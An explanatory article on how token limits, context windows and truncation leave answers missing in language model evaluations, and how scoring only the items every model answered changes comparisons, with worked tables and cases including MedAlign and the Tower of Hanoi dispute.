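# Missing answers from token limits in language model evaluations, and comparison on the items every model answered

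## Tokens, limits and the table of answers

Researchers evaluate a language model by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring its replies. Each question or task, together with its scoring rule, is an item, and the model's result is usually its average score over the items. Some replies cannot be scored, often because of length. A language model can read and write only a limited amount of text in one exchange, so a long document may not fit, or a long answer may be cut off. If this happens to one model more often than to another, their averages cover different items, and a gap between the averages may come from the items rather than the models. Many evaluators therefore compare the models only on the items that all of them answered. How the answers went missing determines what this restriction corrects and what it gets wrong.

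### Tokens and the two limits

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. Token counts are higher than word counts. AI Toolbox, a website that cites Anthropic's documentation, gives roughly 0.555 words per token for Anthropic's recent Claude models, or about 1.8 tokens per word. Developers build different tokenizers, so the same page can take up more tokens in one model than in another.

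The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one request, usually counting prompt and answer together. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the standing instructions, every earlier message, attached documents and images, descriptions of any tools the model may call, and the answer. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. The others have 200,000, which Anthropic equates to about 500 pages. In a 200,000-token window, a prompt of 190,000 tokens leaves at most 10,000 for the answer.

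The output limit is the most tokens a model may generate in one response. Providers set a maximum (128,000 tokens per request for the Claude models with the million-token window), and an evaluator can choose a lower limit. OpenAI lists cost and speed among the reasons to do so. An evaluator cannot always use the same limit for every model. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put one survey question to 249 models at every reasoning setting they offered, which made 666 combinations of model and setting. Kauk allowed 32,768 tokens per reply, except for 51 combinations where the provider's maximum was lower and Kauk had to use that instead.

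Reasoning models are more likely to reach the output limit because they work through a problem before answering, and that working also consists of tokens. OpenAI puts the amount at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. The user never sees these tokens, but OpenAI counts them against both the context window and the output limit. A model can therefore use up the limit before it writes any visible text, leaving the evaluator to pay for the working without receiving an answer. OpenAI advises people who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the working and the answer together.

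The number of tokens a model needs varies widely with the item and the model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three successive OpenAI models 900 public test items, 50 times each, with no cap on reply length. On hard olympiad mathematics, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 7,653 tokens per reply and GPT-5.5 generated 3,705 from the same prompts. On graduate-level knowledge questions, both models needed about 550. Counting the prompt, 5% of GPT-5.4's mathematics exchanges exceeded 20,779 tokens, and 5% of GPT-5.5's exceeded 8,751. Because they set no cap, Xu and Wu lost no answers to truncation. A limit of 16,384 tokens would have cut off at least 5% of GPT-5.4's mathematics replies and a smaller share of GPT-5.5's.

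### One item, from prompt to score

To ask a model one of Xu and Wu's knowledge questions, the evaluation program first builds a prompt containing a brief statement of the task, the question, and an instruction to end with a line that gives the final answer. These prompts averaged about 543 tokens. The program sends the prompt to the developer's API, the channel through which software queries a model, along with settings such as how hard the model should reason and, in most evaluations, an output limit. The model generates a reply, and the API returns the text, a count of the tokens used, and a stop reason, which is a short code for why the generation ended.

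Stop-reason codes are often the only direct evidence that a limit, and not the model, ended an answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for replies that finished naturally, reached the requested output limit, filled the context window, or were declined by the model or a safety filter. OpenAI marks a cut-off response as incomplete and gives the same reason whether the model reached the requested limit or filled the context window. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which covers Amazon's service for running other companies' models, adds codes for malformed output. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, reduces the codes from many providers to six, one of which is "unknown". If the request itself fails, because a server is down or the prompt is too long, the program gets an error message instead of a response, so there is no stop reason.

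When a model replies in prose, the program must still find the answer in the reply. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem: a model can express one idea in many different words, and the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Most evaluators avoid the problem by requiring answers in a fixed format. Xu and Wu's program reads the final line and compares it with the reference answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer letter from the full reply, with a set of text patterns as the fallback.

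Pattern matching alone can fail to find an answer much more often for one model than for another. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), it found no answer in 21.2 per cent of Apertus 70B's replies to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 3.6 per cent of Gemma-3 27B's. On ARC, an easier science test, it failed on 0.1 per cent or less of each model's replies.

If the program finds an answer, it records a score, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A usable response is one complete enough for the evaluation's rule to score.

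### The table of answers

Running every item through every model produces a table with one row per item and one column per model. For each cell, R is 1 if the cell holds a usable response and 0 otherwise. Y is the score, which exists only where R is 1. The table below shows invented values of Y for five items and three models, with a dash where R is 0.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
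| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | – |

Model A answered every item, while Models B and C each lost one answer in five, which is called response attrition. There are at least three ways to turn a column of the table into a single number.

The answered-only score is the sum of Y over a model's filled cells, where it gave a usable response, divided by the number of those cells. Model B has three right out of four, or 0.75. The full-denominator score divides the same sum by the number of items planned, so a missing answer counts as a failure, and Model B drops to three out of five, or 0.6. The common set contains the items where R is 1 in every column, here items 1, 2 and 3. A model's common-set score is its average over those items.

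| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered-only | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Full-denominator | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Common-set | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Model A leads on the first two scores and Model B on the third, though the answers are the same throughout. Model A answered every item, but its score falls from 0.80 to 0.67 on the common set because gaps in the other two models' answers remove items 4 and 5, both of which Model A got right. The full-denominator score equals the answered-only score multiplied by the share of items answered, so Model B's is 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60. The common-set score can't be calculated this way because it depends on which items each model left unanswered.

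Evaluators disagree about which score to report. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses answered-only scoring, which leaves out empty, refused and unreadable replies. It could score 101,977 of 102,048 replies, so the choice can hardly have mattered overall. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing examinations, counts every refusal, unreadable reply and missing output as wrong, so all models are scored on the same 12,484 items.

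An evaluator can remove gaps from a table of answers by dropping models as well as items. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about their preferences in five formats, and 158 of the 3,000 cells had no score. The statistical method required a complete table, so Hung dropped three models, which kept every outcome and format but only 62.5 per cent of the cells.

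Many evaluations run each item several times, so a cell holds several replies. If some are missing and the score is computed from the rest, the cell does not show a dash. Xu and Wu's cells each hold 50 replies, and Y becomes the fraction correct. Kauk ran every combination of model and setting five times and averaged the valid answers; of the 649 combinations in the final analysis, 22 had fewer than five. Inspect does something similar by default. In the example in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one correct run and one run without a verdict combine into a score of 1.0, and the summary counts the item as scored.

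### Why a cell is empty

The table uses the same dash for missing answers, whatever the cause. Some are missing because of token limits. A prompt longer than the context window returns an error instead of a reply. An answer that reaches the output limit is cut off and is called a truncated answer. The truncation rate is the share of responses that end this way.

The truncation rate differs from the share of lost answers because a reply can be cut off and still contain a readable answer, so Hung reports truncation separately from the other categories. Of the eight models, Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained by the company Nous Research, reached the limit on 32.4 per cent of its responses, and no other model exceeded 0.8 per cent. Hermes also gave malformed output on 54.3 per cent of calls. Hung's other categories already add up to about 100 per cent for Hermes, so they must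 include the truncated replies, probably mostly as malformed output. Before the main run, Hung decided not to extract answers from the first line of truncated replies, because such replies in a pilot were off task as well as unfinished.

Answers can be missing for reasons other than length. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and almost never reached the limit. A program may also be unable to read a complete reply. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) reports 185 truncated replies out of 8,640, and three more that were complete but not in the required data format. Technical failures, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, made up most of Kauk's losses. Of 3,330 calls, 70 failed technically, 36 produced nothing in the required format, and 4 had missing or impossible values. Kauk does not list truncation separately, but any truncated replies would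 presumably be among the 36, because the program could not read an incomplete data record.

Xu and Wu sort every reply into one of six exclusive categories: correct, wrong, format failure, refusal, truncation and API error. Few evaluations have records good enough to do this. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found 41 blanks among 4,012 responses, 22 of them from one model, and its records don't fully explain why. The causes were clearer for some models in a second, larger run. Safety guardrails caused all 47 failures of Claude Fable 5, while 757 failures of a Ministral reasoning model left token identifiers in the record but no readable answer. A safety filter, a bad connection and an exhausted token allowance all leave the same empty cell, with R equal to 0 and no Y.

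Often the software fills that cell before anyone looks at it. Inspect's standard scorers mark a reply as incorrect if the expected answer pattern is absent, which would include an answer cut off before its final line. Inspect gives empty replies and detected refusals a separate label, but converts it to zero when combining an item's runs, so the label doesn't appear in the combined score. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, when an item uses up its total token budget, Inspect scores whatever the model had produced by then, nearly always as incorrect. If the grading model returns something unreadable, however, Inspect leaves the item out of the average. A column of zeros and ones can therefore look complete when answers are missing, and an evaluator who wants the true values of R has to recover them from the stop reasons and the records of individual runs.

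## When the prompt is too long for the model

Some answers go missing before the model generates a single token, because the prompt doesn't fit in the context window. If P is the number of tokens in the prompt, G the number the evaluator reserves for the answer, and W the context window, the request fits when

P + G ≤ W

G is usually the output limit set in the request. The instructions, the question and any document must then fit in the remaining W − G tokens, so a higher output limit leaves less room for the document.

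Suppose the document is a novel of one million characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters per token for its Gemini models. At that rate the novel takes 250,000 tokens, and the instructions and question might add 1,000. The evaluator reserves 25,000 tokens for the answer, the minimum that OpenAI recommends to newcomers, and sends the request to two models. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that anyone can download and run, has a window of 262,144 tokens, according to Google's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*.

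| Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (P) | 251,000 | 251,000 |
| Reserved for the answer (G) | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 276,000 | 276,000 |
| Context window (W) | 1,050,000 | 262,144 |
| Room left over | 774,000 | −13,856 |

The request fits easily within GPT-6 Astra's limit but exceeds Gemma's by 13,856 tokens. Reserving only 10,000 tokens for the answer would reduce the total to 261,000, which fits Gemma, but Gemma would then be more likely to run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

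Providers apply the condition differently. OpenAI also caps GPT-6 Astra's input at 922,000 tokens, which is the window minus the longest answer it allows (128,000), so asking for a shorter answer doesn't make room for a longer prompt. The model-hosting company FriendliAI warns in *What is context length, and what limits apply to it?* that it may reject a request if the prompt and the requested output together exceed the window. Anthropic rejects such requests on its older models. On Claude 4.5 and later models, it accepts them if the prompt alone fits, and generation stops if it reaches the end of the window. For example, with a 200,000-token window, a 190,000-token prompt and 32,000 tokens requested for the output, an older model returns an error, while a newer one can still answer in full if it needs no more than 10,000 tokens.

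### Equal windows hold unequal amounts of text

The table assumes that both models' tokenizers average four characters per token, which is unlikely. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, technical papers, Python code, web pages and the digits of π. It measures characters per token for each tokenizer on each kind of text, using 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters. On most kinds of text the highest and lowest ratios differed by roughly 20 to 50%, and on numbers and emojis by 100%. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in Gemini's tokenizer and nine in the early Llama models' tokenizer.

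Roberts and colleagues then multiplied each model's advertised window by its characters per token to get the window's capacity in characters. Models with equal advertised windows had different capacities. For example, suppose two models have 200,000-token windows, but one averages 4 characters per token and the other 4.8. If we ignore the space needed for the answer, the first can hold 800,000 characters and the second 960,000, so a 900,000-character document overflows only the first. Similarly, if Gemma's tokenizer averaged 4.8 characters per token, the novel would take about 208,000 tokens and the request would fit.

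How much text fits also depends on the kind of text. Roberts and colleagues found about 25% more characters per token in essays than in technical writing, so research papers reach the token limit in fewer characters than essays do. Rules of thumb are too coarse for borderline cases. A popular one assumes 0.75 English words per token, but the study found only 0.35 to 0.45 for words drawn at random from a large dictionary database, which means about twice as many tokens as the rule predicts. The study covers models only up to the generation of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, so evaluators using newer models have to count again with each model's own tokenizer.

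### Inputs that still overflow

A single book rarely overflows the largest current windows. The novel in the example takes up about a quarter of a one-million-token window. UK AISI's *∞Bench* describes a benchmark that tests models on inputs beyond 100,000 tokens, a length that Gemma 4 26B can also handle. Overflow is more likely with several books at once, a patient's complete medical record, a large code repository, or an older or smaller model. A prompt can also overflow when it asks a model to compare several candidate answers. Eight answers of 128,000 tokens each come to 1,024,000 tokens before the evaluator adds the question.

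Anthropic also limits the number of images or PDF pages per request, to 600 on models with a one-million-token window and 100 on models with a 200,000-token window. A 150-page scanned file is therefore too long for the 200,000-token models, even if its tokens would fit. Anthropic adds that a request with many images or large documents may reach the limit on request size before the token limit.

An evaluator may get a smaller context window than the model supports. In Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.6 has 500,000 tokens in the chat product, one million in the coding tool Claude Code, and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. This matters to researchers who test models through a chat interface instead of the API. APIs can have reduced limits too. In *Gemma 3n Input Token Count Limit*, a post on Google's developer forum, 3n_developer reported that Google's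 API rejected a prompt of 8,905 tokens because the maximum was 8,192, although the model's window was 32,000.

Evaluators who run a model on their own server often set the maximum length themselves. Oumi, a platform for training and testing models, passes this maximum as a setting to lm-eval, Biderman and colleagues' widely used evaluation program. Some servers also divide one context window among the requests they handle at the same time.

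Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, had to discard a run because the prompt was too long. They were testing whether a model would use the latest version of a fact from a long list of statements. The benchmark labelled one list "32K", but it came to about 37,500 tokens. The server reported a maximum of 32,768 tokens for the model, and the researchers had set the window to only 8,192. In the runs they kept, a search program selected up to 64 or 512 tokens of relevant statements for each question.

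### What software does with an over-long prompt

The simplest way to handle an overlong prompt is to return an error, as Anthropic does on every model when the prompt alone exceeds the context window. If the evaluation software saves the error message, the evaluator can identify the cause later. Since early 2025, Inspect has converted Anthropic's error code for an oversized request into a stop reason for length, so a prompt that was too long may look like a reply that was cut off. An evaluator who expects an overflow can also skip the item for one model, which leaves a gap in the table, or for all models, which removes the row.

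Another option is to reserve fewer tokens for the answer. *Fix vLLM crash when max_gen_toks exceeds model context window* (Ali-Elganzory, 2026) proposed this for an evaluation tool that uses vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models. The tool crashed when the tokens reserved for the answer exceeded the room left by the prompt, and the error message was that at least one prompt was required. The proposed change lowers the output limit to whatever fits. The model then receives the whole question but has fewer tokens for its answer.

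Much software shortens the prompt instead. It may remove the beginning, the end or the middle. Removing the middle preserves instructions at the top and a question at the bottom. According to *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, a page on the vLLM forum, vLLM can keep just the last part of a prompt but has no built-in option to keep just the first part. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, documents a similar option that keeps the last 2,048 tokens by default. With that default, less than 1% of the 251,000-token prompt would reach the model, and any instructions at the top would be lost.

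Inspect can also condense the history of a long agent run, which grows with each step and counts against the context window. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that the evaluator can have a model summarise the history, have Inspect edit it, or use the compaction services of OpenAI and Anthropic. An automatic setting tries the provider's service first and falls back on a summary. By default, compaction starts at 90% of the context window, which Gemma 4 26B would reach at about 236,000 tokens and GPT-6 Astra at 945,000. In a run between those lengths, Gemma would work from a condensed history while GPT-6 Astra still had the original.

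When the score is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts each successive token of a text, evaluators commonly split an over-long text into separate pieces so that the model can process all of it. The model has to predict the first tokens of each piece with almost no preceding text. A shorter context window means more pieces and more of these hard predictions. Biderman and colleagues, citing work by Press and others from 2020, warn that this method systematically favours models with longer windows.

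### Cutting fills the cell but changes the question

An error leaves a gap in the table, but a cut prompt usually produces a reply that the program can score. R is then 1, although the model answered from a shortened document. If the software cuts the prompt for only one model, the item can stay in the common set even though the models received different texts.

*MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano et al., 2023) used medical records to measure the effect, with models that are now long out of date. Clinicians wrote instructions for a hypothetical assistant, such as summarising a patient's most recent annual physical. The researchers paired 303 of these instructions with patient records, and clinicians with access to the full records marked each model's response as correct or incorrect.

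Fleming and colleagues reserved 256 tokens of the model's window for the answer and used the rest for the instruction, the surrounding template and as much of the record as would fit. A window of 32,768 tokens left 32,512 for these three parts, and a window of 2,048 left 1,792. When a record was too long, they cut it from the beginning to keep the most recent notes. Only 19.6% of the records fitted whole into the larger window, and none fitted into the smaller one.

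With the 32,768-token window, GPT-4 answered 60.1% of the instructions correctly. When the researchers cut the window to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell to 51.8%, a net loss of about 25 correct answers. The drop might have been larger if they had kept the oldest notes instead, since some instructions were about recent events.

The restriction also shows how much the window contributed to the gap between models. Vicuña-13B, an open model with a 2,048-token window, answered 35.0% correctly. GPT-4 led it by 25.1 percentage points when each model used its own window, but by only 16.8 points when Fleming and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same text budget, counted with Vicuña's tokenizer. About a third of the original gap came from the amount of text each model could read. A hospital choosing between the two systems would want to include that third, because a longer window is useful in practice, but a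 researcher asking which model makes better use of the same notes would leave it out.

Even the score of 60.1% came mostly from shortened records. In another condition, the researchers gave GPT-4 each whole record in chunks of up to 30,000 tokens, oldest first, and told it to update or keep its answer after each chunk. This raised the share of correct answers to 65.0%, but in the clinicians' rankings the chunked version won 65.8% of its comparisons against the other models, compared with 67.6% for the single-pass version.

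In MedAlign the cut removed older notes, and GPT-4 could still answer about half the instructions. A cut can also remove the only part of the input that matters. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports such a case from an earlier version of the same study. Kirin was testing a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, on pairs of conversations that differed only in the final reply. The probe had to pick the reply that a person had preferred. The software kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which removed the final reply from long conversations. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. In another 34 pairs, the full texts were already the same.

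The probe scored a pair by subtracting its score for one conversation from its score for the other, so identical inputs gave exactly zero. Kirin's rule counted a pair as correct only if the result was above zero, so all 649 identical pairs were marked wrong. The probe's accuracy was 56.5%, or about 4,520 of 8,000 pairs. Leaving out the identical pairs gives 4,520 of 7,351, or 61.5%. Counting each of them as half correct, the expected result of a guess, gives 60.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the rule had reduced the probe's measured advantage over chance by more than a third.

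Kirin then reran the test, cutting the start of each conversation and keeping the end. Only the 34 pairs with matching texts remained identical, and with half credit for ties the accuracy was again 60.6%. The original run had produced a score for every pair, so counting missing answers would not have revealed the problem. Kirin recommends counting how many inputs become identical after the cut.

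## When the answer is cut off before it ends

Even if the whole prompt fits, a model can reach the output limit before it answers, especially a reasoning model that has spent most of its tokens working through the problem.

### How the working crowds out the answer

Suppose an evaluator gives a reasoning model a competition mathematics problem, sets an output limit of 16,384 tokens, and asks for the answer on the last line. The model tries an approach, checks it, finds a mistake and starts again, all of which uses tokens. The limit is a setting in the request and usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model does not shorten its working to fit. If the limit is L and the working takes T tokens, L − T tokens remain for the visible answer.

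If the working takes 12,000 of the 16,384 tokens allowed, the remaining 4,384 are probably enough for a complete solution. If it takes 16,000, only 384 are left, and the solution may break off before the last line. If the working needs 20,000 tokens, the software stops it at the limit and the visible answer is empty. The API still returns a response, with a stop reason for length, but the scoring program finds no last line in it. Depending on its rule, the program records either a 0, as it would for a wrong answer, or an empty cell.

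Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, produced an extreme case by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with thinking switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every reply stopped at the limit, with an average of 256 tokens of working and zero tokens of answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program picked up some correct numbers from the working.

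Much larger limits make this rarer but don't prevent it. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten systems whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Two small models, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B, had a limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and labels combined. In 17 of their 1,686 responses with thinking on, the reasoning used the whole limit and the model gave no label.

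One truncated reply can leave many answers missing. In the main test, each request asked for 17 judgments about one contract. The 4B model ran out of tokens on six of the 123 contracts and lost 102 judgments, while the 9B model ran out on one contract and lost 17. Zhang and colleagues counted the lost judgments as wrong, and the 9B model scored 4.9 percentage points higher. If both models had got 80% of their lost judgments right, which is close to their accuracy in other parts of the study, the gap would have been about 1.7 points. Truncation may therefore account for around two-thirds of the gap, or somewhat less if the contracts with truncated replies were also harder.

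Switching thinking off would have avoided the losses, but accuracy was lower without it. In a separate comparison, the two models answered all 720 requests with thinking off and a limit of 2,048 tokens. With thinking on and the larger limit, five of 720 replies ran out of tokens. Even with those five counted as wrong, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1% for the 4B model and from 74.2% to 82.5% for the 9B model. The models used more than 60 times as many tokens with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues also changed the amount of randomness in the replies, so thinking may not account for all of the improvement.

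### How the score changes with the limit

The truncation rate depends on the output limit and on how long the replies would be without one:

truncation rate at limit L = share of replies that would be longer than L tokens

Verma measured this by running Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at seven token limits, this time with thinking turned off. The prompts, model weights and scoring rule stayed the same, and the model always picked the most probable next token.

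| Output limit (tokens) | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

An accuracy of 0.08% is one right answer out of 1,319. At 1,024 tokens the same model got 1,229 right.

Most of the change comes between 128 and 512 tokens, because that is where most of the replies end. Only 40.8% of them finished within 256 tokens, but 97.0% finished within 512. An evaluator who chose 256 would have cut the typical reply somewhere in its second half or near its end, and would have reported a model that solves half the problems. (Accuracy at 256 tokens is higher than the share of finished replies, so the program must have accepted answers from some unfinished ones.)

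The last step in the table differs from the earlier ones, because doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more replies finish but added only about 15 right answers, although the model got 93% right overall. Either the longest replies were more often wrong, or the program had already found the right answer in some of them before they finished.

Verma's numbers apply to one model and one easy test. A limit of 1,024 tokens would have been far too low for the much longer replies to Xu and Wu's olympiad problems.

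### Why the same limit costs some models and languages more

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how much they write. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen-4B to leave out the parts of its working that contributed least. They tested the original and the retrained model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The original averaged 7,683 tokens per reply and got 30.0% right, while the retrained model averaged 2,253 tokens and got 33.3% right.

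A limit of 4,096 tokens would have cut off many more of the original model's replies than the retrained model's. The original averaged 7,683 tokens per reply under a limit of 8,192, so at least 87% of its replies must have been longer than 4,096. By a similar calculation, at most 55% of the retrained model's replies were that long, and the real figure is probably far lower. The original would therefore have looked much weaker, even though the two models solve about the same number of problems under a higher limit.

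In the same study, a token limit seems to have determined some of the scores. Two larger models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Kimi family, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems. They would have that average if every reply was cut off at 2,048 tokens. Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 9,361 tokens on the same problems, so it must have been allowed more tokens. If the limit did cut off the two models' replies, their zeros are not evidence that they can't solve the problems.

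Some of the extra length is wasted. Zeng and colleagues describe replies that keep returning to the same reasoning until much of the token allowance is gone. In one reply, the model wrote "Wait" at token 1,273 and reopened a step it had already confirmed, which used about 700 tokens. In the worst case, a model repeats the same text until it reaches the limit.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) set a token limit mainly because of loops in *PowerBench*, a test of whether models refuse requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. They turned reasoning off and allowed 5,000 tokens, far more than a normal reply needs. Of 495,936 responses from 24 models, 2,194 (0.44%) reached the limit. The rate varied widely among the eight languages of the main test, which had 18,432 responses each. It was at most 0.16% in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and German, 0.38% in Chinese,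 1.30% in Hindi and 5.37% in Swahili. In Swahili, 989 responses reached the limit, compared with 25 in English.

Two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses. Amazon's nova-2-lite reached the limit on 85.03% of its Swahili responses and NVIDIA's nemotron-3.5-lightning on 24.74%. Without them, the Swahili rate falls to 0.86%. Ten of the 24 models had no truncated Swahili responses. A language's average truncation rate can therefore be high because one model hardly works in that language, even if many others work well.

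Another language model judged every response, including the truncated ones, and was instructed to count off-topic text and vague filler as refusals. Among the Swahili responses to requests about power, it marked 56% of the truncated ones as refusals, compared with 17% of the rest. A model stuck in a loop could therefore appear cautious. Martorell and colleagues left the two worst models out of their comparison of languages. For requests to take power from someone else, dropping all truncated responses lowered the Swahili refusal rate only from 26.6% to 25.4%.

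Even when no loop occurs, language affects how much of an answer fits within the limit, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens per word than others. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put the same questions to five models in English and Norwegian. When question and answer were both in Norwegian, the answers were 20% shorter in words than when both were in English, but 31% longer in tokens, or about 2.3 tokens per Norwegian word and 1.4 per English word. The researchers counted tokens with one tokenizer for all five models, so each model's own count would differ somewhat. At these rates, a limit of 1,000 tokens, which applied to three of the five models, holds roughly 700 words of English but only 430 of Norwegian.

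Nguyen and colleagues did not save the stop reasons, so they looked for responses that ended without punctuation. They found 110, including 58 Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions (about 17% of that group) and 14 English answers to English questions (about 4%). The method is rough, since a complete answer that ends in a list may have no full stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 21 of the 110, but most of these probably weren't truncated, because its limit was 2,000 tokens and its English answers averaged only 171 words. DeepSeek V3 gives clearer evidence for the effect of language, as all 13 of its cases were Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions.

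### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers argued publicly over whether an output limit could explain a well-known negative result. The argument centred on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and N discs of different sizes, stacked by size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

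To free the largest disc, the player must first move the other N − 1 discs out of the way. Then the player moves the largest disc and puts the other N − 1 back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N discs, then

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the moves one by one, so a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs and then fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain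 complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the answers might simply have been too long. Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move, which gives these lengths for one complete list:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
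| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

No model could have listed the moves for 13 or more discs within the token limit, however well it reasoned. But the collapse started at seven or eight discs, where the list takes up less than a twentieth of the limit.

The first version of Lawsen's paper put the critical size much lower. It assumed that a model would write out all the moves so far after each new one. For M moves, this would take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens, or 20,160 for six discs and 81,280 for seven. The limit would then have stopped the models almost exactly where their accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models don't write their answers this way. In the revised version, Lawsen uses the single list and accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

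Lawsen then argues that the models chose to stop early. In another user's attempt to reproduce the experiment, a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". This is a different objection, because the model ends such a reply itself, so the stop reason would be the one for a finished answer and a higher limit would not help. As further evidence, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

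Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which leaves out all sizes above 12 discs. Their best evidence is the position of the first wrong move. With eight discs, the models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50 of 255. With 10 discs, they went wrong within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. If the token limit had caused the failures, the moves would have been correct until the list broke off. At 10 tokens per move, an error at move 50 comes about 500 tokens into the list.

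They also tested whether the models merely lacked the method. When the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. This weakens the evidence from Lawsen's programs, since a model can know the algorithm and still fail to carry it out for 255 moves. On another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, the models already failed at a size that takes only 11 moves. (Lawsen had found that larger versions of that puzzle had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them.)

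Other researchers saw the collapse without any truncation. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude and DeepSeek models on up to eight discs with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero even though no response reached the limit, so the limit did not cause the collapse in their experiment. They also let two of the models make one move at a time and see the result, so that neither had to write a long list of moves. These two models failed with fewer discs than before and often went back to positions they had already visited. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of discs at which each model fails is uncertain.

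*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, given seven discs, made an illegal move at step 23, carried on, and reported at step 63 that all the discs had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the puzzle in stages and found that it used fewer tokens once the puzzle was too hard for it, because it failed in the early stages. Shojaee and colleagues had seen a similar drop in the length of their models' reasoning. Both results count against the idea that the models were running out of tokens.

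Long answers can contain errors even when they fit within the token limit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets T tokens right with probability p^T. At p = 0.999, a list of 2,550 tokens comes out right only about 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choice was causing such errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, compared with 18.2% under the usual random choice, so this randomness doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy.

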